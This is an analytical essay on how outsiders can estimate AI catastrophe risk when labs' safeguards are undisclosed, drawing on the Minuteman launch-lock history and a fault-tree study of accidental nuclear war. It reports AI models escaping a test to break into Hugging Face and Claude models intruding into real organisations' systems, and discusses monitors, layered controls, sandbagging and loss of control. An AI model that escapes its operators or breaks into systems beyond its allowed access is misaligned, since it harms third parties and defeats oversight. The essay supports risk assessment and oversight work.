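# Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe when the safeguards are secret

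## What outside forecasters are trying to estimate

Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe means putting a probability on AI causing mass death or comparable damage, either because someone uses a system for that purpose or because the system escapes its operators' control. The estimate depends heavily on safeguards inside a handful of companies: who can use a model, what can delay its release, and who on the staff can refuse. An outside forecaster is anyone who makes the estimate without access to the private information of the company or government concerned. Legislators, insurers and most academic researchers are in that position.

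On 29 September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, briefed reporters in Washington. Chan said that models running inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed", according to *'We can't trust them completely'* in Fortune (Gioino, 2026). He also doubted that the tests companies publish before a release reflect how they use their models. Chan named no specific case, so his statements alone are weak evidence of how common these practices are.

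The companies' own accounts are firmer evidence that they sometimes run models without their usual safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its deployment safeguards "were intentionally not enabled" because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while running without the monitoring and the classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) that Anthropic puts on its public versions. A careful reader of both companies' descriptions of their safeguards would have had little idea how often they ran models without them.

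### The events and the safeguards

A catastrophic action is an act, by a person using AI or by an AI system itself, that causes mass death or comparable damage. Any forecast of one needs a stated threshold, because the companies do not share one, and two forecasters who agree on everything else can publish estimates ten times apart if their thresholds differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for the worst risks, uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses the specific thresholds set by law separately. OpenAI has two frameworks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) notes that the other may define catastrophic risk differently.

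Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, such as when a science graduate uses a chatbot's help to make and release a pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop them. An example would be agents that copy themselves to outside computers and keep running after the company orders a shutdown. The Hugging Face break-in meets only the first part of this definition, because OpenAI did not want it but Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it.

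A safeguard is anything meant to stop a catastrophic action, whether software, a procedure or a person. Three kinds matter most here.

- **Access control** limits who can use a model, or what it will do for them. Anthropic's classifiers block help with biological weapons, for example, and the company exempts some trusted users from them.
- **A deployment gate** is a test or approval that a model must pass before the company releases it or uses it internally. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.
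- **A veto point** is a person or body with the power to stop a release or an action. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on deployment plans.

Outsiders can easily mistake an advisory body for one that can block a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, but under the 2025 framework the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. A board committee "provides oversight", but outsiders cannot tell from that phrase whether the committee could halt a release against the leadership's wishes.

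Safety checks at public release also miss risks from internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains that employees use a new model for their ordinary work before the public gets it. At that stage the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Public release is the moment that matters for misuse by strangers, but a loss of control could happen earlier.

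### Three numbers, multiplied

The yearly risk breaks into three parts:

*expected catastrophes per year = serious attempts per year × chance that every safeguard fails in an attempt × chance that such a failure ends in catastrophe*

A serious attempt is one, by a person or an AI system, that could plausibly end in catastrophe if nothing blocked it. The last term is included because an attempt can get past the safeguards and still fail. For example, someone with a working recipe for a pathogen may botch the laboratory work.

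Take some invented numbers. There are 20 serious attempts a year, every safeguard fails in 1 attempt in 1,000, and 1 such failure in 10 ends in catastrophe. Then 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.002, or about one chance in 500 each year. (Strictly this is an expected number of catastrophes, but when it is so small the probability of at least one is almost the same.)

The 1 in 1,000 might come from three safeguards that each fail one time in ten, independently of each other. If staff switch one off to run a test, the chance that the other two both fail is 1 in 100, and the yearly risk rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. At those rates, the chance of catastrophe over ten years rises from 2% to 18%. A forecaster who doesn't know this will still estimate the yearly risk at 1 in 500, so a tenfold error about the safeguards makes the estimate ten times too low.

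Assuming that the safeguards fail independently is also optimistic. One fault or decision can disable several safeguards at once, which is called a shared cause of failure. If the three safeguards always failed together, the chance of total failure would be 1 in 10 and the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.2 a year, a hundred times the original figure. OpenAI describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, confining it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. If one layer breaks, another is meant to prevent or limit the damage. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether the layers break for different reasons, which is hard to judge from a description.

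A tenfold error in either of the other two terms would distort the answer just as much. Outsiders have some public evidence about attempts by people, such as court records and the history of past attacks, but the evidence about attempts by AI systems sits in company logs. When Anthropic went back through 141,006 of its test runs in July 2026, it found six in which Claude had got into a real organisation's systems, or about one run in 23,500, a figure Anthropic itself did not have until it looked. None of the six came close to a catastrophe, and it is debatable whether they count as attempts in the sense needed here. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, and it considers the episodes closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

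It makes sense to estimate the risks from misuse and loss of control separately, then add them, because a classifier that blocks a stranger's request gives no protection in a test run without it. The terms in each estimate also affect one another. Good access control may deter some people from trying, so a forecaster who revises the middle term may also need to revise the first.

### What the companies publish

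Companies now publish three main kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it intends to do when a model acquires them. A system card is published with a new model and gives its test results. The third kind, the risk report, is newer. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 report that system cards mainly assess the models, whereas a risk report also examines the company's protections, including its security controls. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's staff write internal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the company promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with each frontier release. Laws now govern some of this publishing, chiefly in California and the European Union.

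These documents change often. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its fifth version that year. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The 2025 rules quoted above may therefore not last.

Forecasters will seldom find a number for the middle term in these reports. Anthropic commits to discussing how effective its protections are, but its policy does not require it to give a failure rate or a count of serious attempts to get past them. A risk report must include an unreleased model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those of models in earlier reports. The company also commits to reporting "noteworthy" departures from its stated practice, even temporary ones, but generally in the next report. If a safeguard were off for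 weeks in spring, outsiders might not read about it until autumn, and might never read about it if the company did not consider it noteworthy.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Sometimes the company knows how a safeguard works and how often it fails but doesn't tell outsiders. Anthropic's policy lets it redact risk reports for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety. Public safety is a fair reason, since a detailed account of a classifier's weak spots would help the people the classifier is meant to stop. Governments also withhold information. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, noted that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but was not releasing it.

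Disclosure, either to everyone or to a reader whom outsiders trust, would remedy this kind of ignorance. Anthropic's policy allows outside reviewers to see a nearly complete report and comment publicly on whether the redactions matter. It guarantees this review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review at any time. At least 200 employees receive the full text. If none of them objects publicly, that is mildly reassuring, though concern for their careers might keep them silent.

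Disclosure helps much less when the company itself doesn't know what its model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but never an upper one. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. On one benchmark, it exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single try and all of them when allowed several. A company that had published the 5% figure in good faith would have understated the model's ability by a factor of fourteen.

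Barnett and Thiergart think misuse is the easier risk to test for, because the testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out what a model can do. A system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had found, or deliberately do badly on the test. Their point about method still holds, and OpenAI concedes something close to it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

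Insiders can be just as ignorant about ordinary things. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor that ran its hacking tests knew that the test machines were connected to the internet. At OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool correctly raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call wrongly decided that the test did not need to stop. Outsiders who read the company's files beforehand would have shared its mistaken confidence. It would help more to have new evidence from independent teams' attacks on the safeguards and from full records of past failures, including those that hurt nobody.

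Outsiders also cannot tell whether some safeguards are switched on, even when a company has described them in public and they may work well. Anthropic says the protections on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the three break-ins. That may well be true, but those protections were not running. Anthropic also said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests that an employee could do so at the time.

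Even a modest doubt of this kind raises the estimate. If the forecaster in the invented example allows a 10% chance that one of the three safeguards is off, the chance that everything fails becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019. The yearly risk nearly doubles, from one in 500 to about one in 260, and more than half of that risk comes from the case in which the company is not doing what it says.

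OpenAI has said that it monitors all use of its frontier models in research and can halt their output there within 35 seconds of an order. Outsiders cannot tell from such a description, however detailed, whether the monitor is running at a given time. The same doubt applied to the launch locks on American nuclear missiles. Resolving it requires logs that the company cannot secretly edit, or someone on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that assessors from four outside organisations would examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Whatever they confirm will be true of the days they were there, and forecasters will have to decide how long to keep relying on it.

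## The launch locks on American Minuteman missiles

The Minuteman is a long-range nuclear missile that the United States has kept in underground silos since 1962. Only the president may order its use. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to 1948. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, believed that coded locks on the missiles helped to enforce the rule. According to a former launch officer, the locks were there, but the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it.

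### Kennedy's order and McNamara's belief

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy signed that June, committed the government to buy "permissive links" for all the nuclear weapons it had sent, or would send, to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. A permissive link, later called a permissive action link, is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon that keeps it from working until someone enters the right number. News accounts often connect this order to the Minuteman locks, but it did not cover Minuteman missiles.

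Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him that such a lock might stop a single deranged person, meet the legal requirement of American control, restrain American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to whoever seized it. Wiesner thought the equipment then available would work well against a deranged individual but could not fully protect a stolen weapon. He also stressed that headquarters could, if it had to, give the number to the American officer guarding the weapon, and control would "revert" to what it had been. He seems to have meant this to reassure people worried about readiness. The former launch officer says something close to this happened with Minuteman.

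The Air Force was looking at Minuteman separately. The redacted *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016) lists papers from August 1961 on protecting the missile against inadvertent and unauthorised launch. It is less clear what McNamara then ordered. The best-known evidence is a conversation in January 2004, when Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, asked him what he had believed in the 1960s. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to it that the Minuteman force got its locks, and that he considered them essential. When Blair told him about the zeros, he answered, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged. Who the hell authorized that?", according to Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004).

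Blair said that Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had quietly chosen the zeros to get around the safeguard. As part of his launch checklist, he had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero. He served on the crews only from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, so he could not have seen the decision, which he places in the 1960s.

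### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are supposed to fire whenever a legitimate order arrives and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019) describes how nuclear states have shifted between the two aims. The aims conflict because almost anything that blocks an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one. If a missile needs a code from headquarters, and a Soviet attack has destroyed headquarters or its radio links, the crew can't launch it.

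According to Blair, Strategic Air Command worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying a real order. He cites no document that records this reasoning, but the incentive is easy to see. A commander whose missiles failed to launch in a war would have failed at his whole job, while a lock that did nothing would cause him trouble only if someone tried to misuse a missile, and nobody did. In *MAD Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) argued that the same preference for usable weapons over safe ones shaped the whole arsenal, and that presidents and defence secretaries often did not know how large the dangers were.

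The two-person rule works without any code. It requires two qualified people to be present, or to agree, at any step that involves a nuclear weapon, so that nobody can act alone. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) describes how the two officers in a Minuteman launch centre kept their keys in a red box with two combination locks, one for each officer. They also had to turn the keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

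Blair explains that a single crew's launch command counts as one "vote", and a second crew normally has to add its own. Without a second vote, the missiles launch only after a timer of at least thirty minutes runs out, and any other surviving crew in the squadron can veto the launch before then. Air Force Magazine (1988) also reported that a crew miles away could stop colleagues who tried to launch without an order. Two officers who both went insane would therefore have had a hard time starting a war, whatever the code was.

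The two-person rule works only if the second person can resist. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) show that in 1961 Congressman Chet Holifield ridiculed the version that protected American missiles in Italy. He pointed out that the Italians could hit the American officer over the head and take his key.

A coded lock helps with that problem if the code is somewhere else. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authentication codes, which prove that an order is genuine, from enabling codes, which physically unlock a missile or a warhead. The distinction matches one they draw between authority and ability. The president had the authority to launch. If the enabling code was already in the launch centre, the crews had the ability, and only the other crews and their own discipline stood in the way. (Neither type of code helps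 with false alarms in early warning, because a president who believed one would send a genuine order.)

### The Air Force's denial and Blair's reply

After press reports in 2013 revived the story that the launch code had been eight zeros, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Air Force answered in 2014 that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*. The reply, as quoted by Commonplace Facts (2020), also said that a crew must first enable the missile, and that two launch centres must then order it to fire, using codes that the centres do not store.

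Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's technical manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 shows the enable panel with all eight code wheels at zero, their setting "under normal conditions". Step 5 of its launch checklist was to turn the enable switch 45 degrees, and no step involved entering a code. The March 1978 manual has a different panel and a new step, 16A, "Insert unlock code". Blair says that no earlier edition, back to 1962, mentioned unlock codes.

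Blair's strongest evidence is Strategic Air Command's declassified internal history for 1977. The command's historians wrote that it needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code" from the centre. After the change, the code would arrive only with an order to launch. Blair is an interested party and chose which passages to quote, but he gives page numbers, and neither the checklist nor the history was written to win this argument. Together, the two documents establish that before 1977 a crew needed no secret number from outside to unlock its missiles.

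The evidence does not quite establish that the code was eight zeros. The 1973 manual, in a passage Blair himself quotes, describes the switch as releasing a "secure code" to the panel that sends the enable command. On a later version of the console, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, enabling takes both an unlock code from the launch order and a secure code already in the equipment. If the older panel worked similarly, the zeros on the wheels were only one input, and the missile received a different signal. The Air Force's denial could then be literally true, even though any crew could unlock its missiles by turning a switch. This is a guess about what the Air Force meant. The exact wording of the denial is also uncertain, because Blair quotes it with the words "enable or launch" and Nextgov has only "enable".

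Whatever its wording, the reply did not tell members of Congress who read it the most important fact, that the arrangement changed in 1977. Blair complains that it described the later arrangement as if it had applied throughout the 1970s, and illustrated it with the new panel.

Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who had studied permissive action links as an outsider, made a different criticism in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004). He pointed out that Blair had confused two devices. A permissive action link is inside the warhead, behind a barrier against tampering. The Minuteman lock was a "use control" system, which governs the missile. A thief who removed the warhead would leave the missile's lock behind, but would still face a permissive action link if the warhead had one. Bellovin is right, so Blair's story is not evidence that the locks on the NATO weapons were useless.

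Bellovin went further and wrote that permissive action links had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. That fits Minuteman but is too strong in general, since Wiesner's list included misuse by "our own" forces and Kennedy's order covered weapons in American hands. Bellovin was not particularly surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon feared a malfunction in wartime, but he did not defend the Air Force and thought Blair had been right about the danger of someone capturing a silo.

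The public evidence does not show who chose the zeros, or whether that person meant to defeat an order from McNamara. McNamara may have approved the hardware and never asked who would hold the number. Someone may also have told him the locks were working.

### Why real codes arrived in 1977

After leaving the Air Force, Blair lobbied for working locks, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article on the terrorist threat to nuclear programmes. His 2004 essay mentions the article and then says the locks came into use in 1977, which makes it sound as though the warning had worked. Bellovin also thought officials had reacted quickly. But the command's own history gives a more ordinary reason for the change, as Blair also did in 2015.

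Strategic Air Command introduced a programme called Rivet Save to save money on crews. Previously, two crews shared a tour, one on duty underground while the other rested on the surface. Rivet Save cut the number of crew members by a third and shortened the tour from 36 hours to 24, according to Nuclear Companion. One crew now stayed underground for the whole tour, so the Air Force had to let one officer sleep while the other watched the missiles. The National Park Service dates the new shifts at one South Dakota base to July 1977. Because a sleeping officer could not check what the other was doing, the command removed the enabling code from the underground room.

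Blair adds that the crews had been sleeping on duty for years, against the rules, and that the Air Force tolerated it. A former officer interviewed by the Park Service remembered only that crews "were not supposed to sleep". If Blair is right, two safeguards that an outsider would have counted in 1970, the lock and the presence of a second officer, were weaker than the rules implied.

The effect of the 1977 change on risk depended on both the sleeping and the outside code. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the other crews' veto, that one officer in 100,000 would attempt an unauthorised launch in a given year, and that an alert partner would fail to stop him one time in 100. The yearly chance of a launch per officer is then one in 10 million. If the partner is usually asleep and fails to stop him half the time, the chance rises fiftyfold, to one in 200,000. If an outside code then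 stops all but one attempt in 1,000, it falls to one in 200 million, a twentieth of the original figure. An outside forecaster who had heard about only one part of the change would have raised the estimate fiftyfold if that part was the sleeping, or cut it by a factor of a thousand if it was the code.

### Lessons for a forecaster

A safeguard's equipment may pass a test even when the safeguard is not operating. Missile crews checked daily that the enabling mechanism responded correctly, but a lock can pass such a test with the key left in it. The daily test of the command that blocks a launch was more informative because it used the real code and showed that a crew could stop a missile. When a company reports that its monitor catches 95% of bad actions in a test, a forecaster still needs to know who can turn the monitor off and how often they do.

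McNamara's confidence should count for little as evidence, even though he was sincere and ran the Defense Department. He knew what he had ordered or approved, but he relied on others, such as the lieutenants in the launch centres, to know how the wheels on the locks were actually set. The directors of an AI company similarly rely on their staff to know whether its safeguards are in place.

Official denials need a close reading because they can be true even if the worrying thing happened. On at least one reading, this applies to the Air Force's reply. Similarly, a company asked whether it had ever released a model "without safety testing" could truthfully say no after a single afternoon of tests. A forecaster can learn more by asking about procedure, such as what a crew member had to do, step by step, to launch a missile in 1973. The checklist settled more of this dispute than anybody's statement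 did. An AI company's nearest equivalents are the instructions for staff on call, the list of people who can grant exemptions, and the record of when each safeguard was off.

No crew launched a missile without authority between 1962 and 1977, but that record would not have exposed the problem with the lock. The lock contributed nothing to the record, though a forecaster might have given it some of the credit. Fifteen years without an event are also weak evidence of safety when the event is rare. Even if the chance of an unauthorized launch had been 18% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of no such launch in fifteen years, so the record by itself rules out only very high risks.

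### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

The comparison works best for internal deployment, where a fairly small number of trusted staff run powerful systems with safeguards that get in the way of their work. OpenAI's motive for leaving safeguards off before the Hugging Face break-in resembles the one Blair attributes to Strategic Air Command, which was to remove an obstacle to the job. But OpenAI left them off for a particular test and disclosed this within months, whereas the all-zero codes apparently stayed in place for years, and the Air Force was still disputing in 2014 that they had been used.

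This approach works much less well for public access to AI models. Some 200 officers, on duty in about 100 launch centres, controlled the full force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles at any moment. The Air Force gave them security clearances and watched for signs of trouble such as bad debts or stress at home. An AI company sells access to millions of strangers. If a model has ten million users and one in 100,000 wants help with mass murder, that is 100 people. If each of them rewords the request 100 times, a filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts would let ten through. A launch lock that good would probably never have failed, because a serious attempt might come once in decades, if at all.

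Outsiders can test some AI safeguards themselves, which civilians could not do with the Minuteman launch locks. Anyone with an account can try to get a dangerous answer out of a public model, and researchers regularly do. This makes the controls on public models much easier to judge than a company's internal ones.

The hardware also made missile safeguards slow to change. The old panels stayed in place for years, so a forecaster given an honest look at a launch centre in 1970 would have learned a good deal about its safeguards in 1975. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force still changes the Minuteman codes only once a year, and the work at a single site can take up to 20 hours. An AI company can rewrite a filter, or exempt a team from it, in an afternoon, so an inspector's findings go out of date much sooner. The company can also repair a fault much faster than the Air Force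 could replace its panels.

The always/never conflict also takes a different form at an AI company. A missile crew may launch only on a single order from one person. The company has to tell good requests from bad ones all day, and the same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning to harm people. Customers complain at once when a filter blocks legitimate work, but a dangerous answer may draw no complaint. The pressure to loosen the safeguard is therefore probably steadier than it was in the silos, where neither kind of mistake showed up from day to day.

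The comparison is weakest for loss of control. Locks and two-person rules are designed to guard against people, because a missile does nothing until somebody acts. In the Hugging Face case, the models themselves found the way out. A forecaster who uses failure rates from nuclear command to estimate the risk of losing control of AI will probably get numbers that are too low.

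## An estimate of accidental nuclear war from public records

Coded locks and two-person rules do not stop a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate how often this might happen in the United States or Russia, using only unclassified information, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Specialists call a nuclear war "inadvertent" when a country wrongly concludes that it is under nuclear attack and fires what it believes is a counter-attack. The study left out deliberate first strikes and launches by rogue crews.

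The three researchers were in much the same position as someone judging an AI company from outside. They knew the outline of the safeguards and had some old counts of how often false alarms got past the first ones. But the last safeguard, a leader's refusal to act on a false warning, had hardly ever been tested.

### From an alarm to a launch

The American warning system uses satellites, which detect the hot exhaust of a missile, and radars, which track missiles in flight. If one type of sensor picks up something suspicious, the operators hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second type seems to confirm a launch, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. They call a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president and the defence secretary, only when they have high confidence in the warning. The president must then decide whether to fire before the incoming missiles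 can prevent a coordinated reply. The three conferences are in effect low-level, middle-level and top-level alarms.

Barrett and colleagues turned this procedure into a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to study how a nuclear power station could fail. The disaster goes at the top, and the events that could lead to it branch out below. Where several things must all happen, the analyst multiplies the rate of the first event by the probability of each later step. Where any one of several events is enough, the analyst adds their rates. In calm times the main branch is:

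*mistaken launches per year = middle-level alarms per year × chance that an alarm reaches the top level × chance that the leader then launches*

A second branch covers crises. It has the same steps, but during a crisis a low-level alarm that the operators cannot explain in time also counts as a middle-level one. (A terrorist nuclear attack that looked like the other country's work could also start the sequence, but it added little to the total.) The yearly risk is the sum of the two branches.

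### The inputs

Barrett and colleagues took their alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year, or 999 in all. Only six alarms reached the middle level, and there is no public record of a top-level conference in the United States. The first check therefore stopped more than 99% of false alarms, and 999 cases are enough to be fairly sure of that rate. The rate for the second check is less certain because only six alarms reached it.

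They had no newer data, so they applied these counts to both countries and to every year from 1975 to 2012. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s.

Their most likely rate for a serious crisis was one in fifty years, which counts only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They allowed for zero to three crises in fifty years, each lasting 13 to 30 days. At the most likely rate, a crisis is under way on about one day in 850. But a three-week crisis is long enough for each country to have about eight low-level alarms.

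Those alarms are dangerous if the operators run out of time to explain them. Barrett and colleagues used 3.5 minutes as a typical value for the average time needed to explain an alarm, and assumed that the chance of an alarm remaining unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−w/3.5). If Russia seemed to be under attack from missiles based in the United States, its leaders would have about 16 minutes in a crisis, and only 1% of alarms would still be unexplained by then. If the missiles seemed to come from a submarine near the coast, the leaders would have almost no time, and nearly every alarm would still be unexplained.

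The researchers gave Russia shorter decision times than the United States but otherwise assumed, for convenience, that its sensors and procedures worked much like the American ones. They knew of some differences. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to the paper mentions that Russia can send out a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though perhaps under stricter criteria. The two systems later became less alike. By November 2015 Russia had only one working early-warning satellite, according to Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. With so little coverage, Russian officers would have found it harder to be sure that an alarm was false.

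### A step that has never failed

No leader has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so there are no past failures from which to calculate a rate. Barrett and colleagues used a standard method for such cases. If a safeguard's chance of failing any one test is *p*, the probability that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − p)^n. They began with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any tests are considered. After *n* passes and no failures, Bayes' theorem gives the density f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, whose mean is 1/(n + 2).

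After ten tests without a failure, the expected chance of failure is 1/12, or 8.3%. After 100 it is 1/102, just under 1%. It never falls to zero, which is sensible, but the uniform prior also implies a 50% chance of failure on the first test, which is an odd assumption about a safeguard designed to work. A forecaster who expected a failure about once in 100 times could start as if 98 tests had already succeeded, which changes the formula to 1/(n + 100).

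| Tests without a failure | Uniform prior | Prior expecting 1 failure in 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.99% | 34 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.91% | 9 |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.5% | 2 |

The two forecasters' estimates are within a factor of two of each other after 100 tests, but with only one test, each estimate comes almost entirely from the forecaster's prior.

The leader's decision is among the steps in this table with the least evidence. Barrett and colleagues found one test of it in calm times, in 1995, when Russia's warning system identified a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible missile from an American submarine and the country's leaders chose not to fire. From that one test without a launch, the method estimates a one-in-three chance of launching next time. They found no tests during crises, for which the method gives one in two. They concede that the method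 is better at producing a range than a best estimate, and that its weakness is most obvious at this step. A one-in-three chance is hard to believe for a leader in calm times, though nothing on the public record proves it wrong.

The same arithmetic can give misleading results for AI. Claude got into real organisations' systems in six of Anthropic's test runs, and no catastrophe followed. If those runs count as six tests of whatever keeps a break-in from becoming a catastrophe, the uniform prior puts the chance of catastrophe at one in eight per break-in. None of the six came close to a catastrophe, so a sensible prior would put the chance far lower.

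The rule also means that the number of middle-level alarms barely changes the estimate for the calm-time branch. Barrett and colleagues assumed that no middle-level alarm had ever reached the top level, and set *n* to the number of middle-level alarms so far. On average there would be about 1.7 of these a year in the two countries together, or 63 in 37 years. The next one would then have a 1-in-65 chance of reaching the top, so leaders would face a top-level alarm about 0.026 times a year. Multiplying this by one in three gives 0.9% a year. With half as many alarms, *n* would fall to 32 and the chance of reaching the top would rise to 1 in 34, so the answer would still be close to 0.9%.

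This is a rough reconstruction with averages in place of the full ranges, but Barrett and colleagues saw the effect in their own tests. When they lowered the alarm rates, the estimated risk fell by less than the alarms did. The age of the alarm counts is therefore a smaller problem for the calm-time figure than it first appears. That figure depends mostly on the 37 years without a known failure at the middle step, and on the one in three. (The 37 years are themselves debatable, because Barrett and colleagues elsewhere describe the Norwegian rocket as roughly a top-level alarm. With one failure in *n* tests the rule gives 2/(n + 2), twice as much.)

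### The results, and a fact that governments keep vague

Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. They did this once assuming that a leader might launch in calm times and once assuming that this was essentially impossible.

| Assumption | Mean risk per year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launch could happen in calm times or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
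| A launch could happen only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of runs produced very high risks. A forecaster who accepts the model and wants to estimate the chance of war next year should use the mean.

The absence of such a war does little to narrow these ranges. At 2% a year, the chance of getting through 37 years without one would be about 47%, and even at 7% a year, about 7%. By the paper's calculation, the peaceful record gives statistical grounds for rejecting only annual estimates above roughly 8%.

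The two rows differ only in whether either country would ever fire on warning while relations were calm. Someone who knew that neither would do so could halve the mean and cut the median by two-thirds. Barrett and colleagues suggest that defence planners may have deliberately encouraged some of the doubt about launch policy because it complicates an enemy's plans. If so, outsiders shouldn't expect that doubt to clear up with time.

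Even so, halving the mean is a small change when the top of the 90% range is 350 times the bottom. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about what a leader would do with a few minutes to decide. No government could disclose that, because the leader probably doesn't know.

Some safeguards would work only if outsiders could not see them. Barrett and colleagues modelled a proposal by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, for each country to secretly take its missiles off alert part of the time, so that an attacker could never tell when to strike. If both countries did this half the time, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, but an outside forecaster could not know that it had fallen. Another proposal was to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast, to give its leaders more time to check an alarm. If both countries did this, and each could convince the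 other that its submarines had moved, the median would fall to 0.3%. Similarly, secrecy helps to protect an AI filter, but a promise to delay a release reassures rivals only if they can check it.

### Two readings of a near miss

A false alarm that comes to nothing can support opposite conclusions. An optimist would point out that, as far as anyone outside knows, none of the 999 American alarms reached the president, so the safeguards worked. A pessimist would answer that a system with 143 false alarms a year will eventually have one that nobody catches in time. The fault tree includes both effects. Each near miss raises the estimate by adding to the number of dangerous events, but also lowers it by adding to the number of tests that some later safeguard has passed. In the calm-time branch, these two effects nearly cancelled out.

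In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, describes a case in which the pessimists would have been right. Before July 2000 the airliner Concorde had never had a fatal crash. But its tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. The fatal crash that month began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank. An analyst with the maintenance records could have seen the danger, partly because data from other aircraft would have helped estimate how often a leak leads to a fire and a fire to a crash. Far less data exists for estimating the final steps to nuclear war.

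Experts disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that led or might have led to nuclear war, of which only the Second World War actually did. The paper does not assess how close the others came. It cites Patricia Lewis and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that many came quite close, and Bruno Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had.

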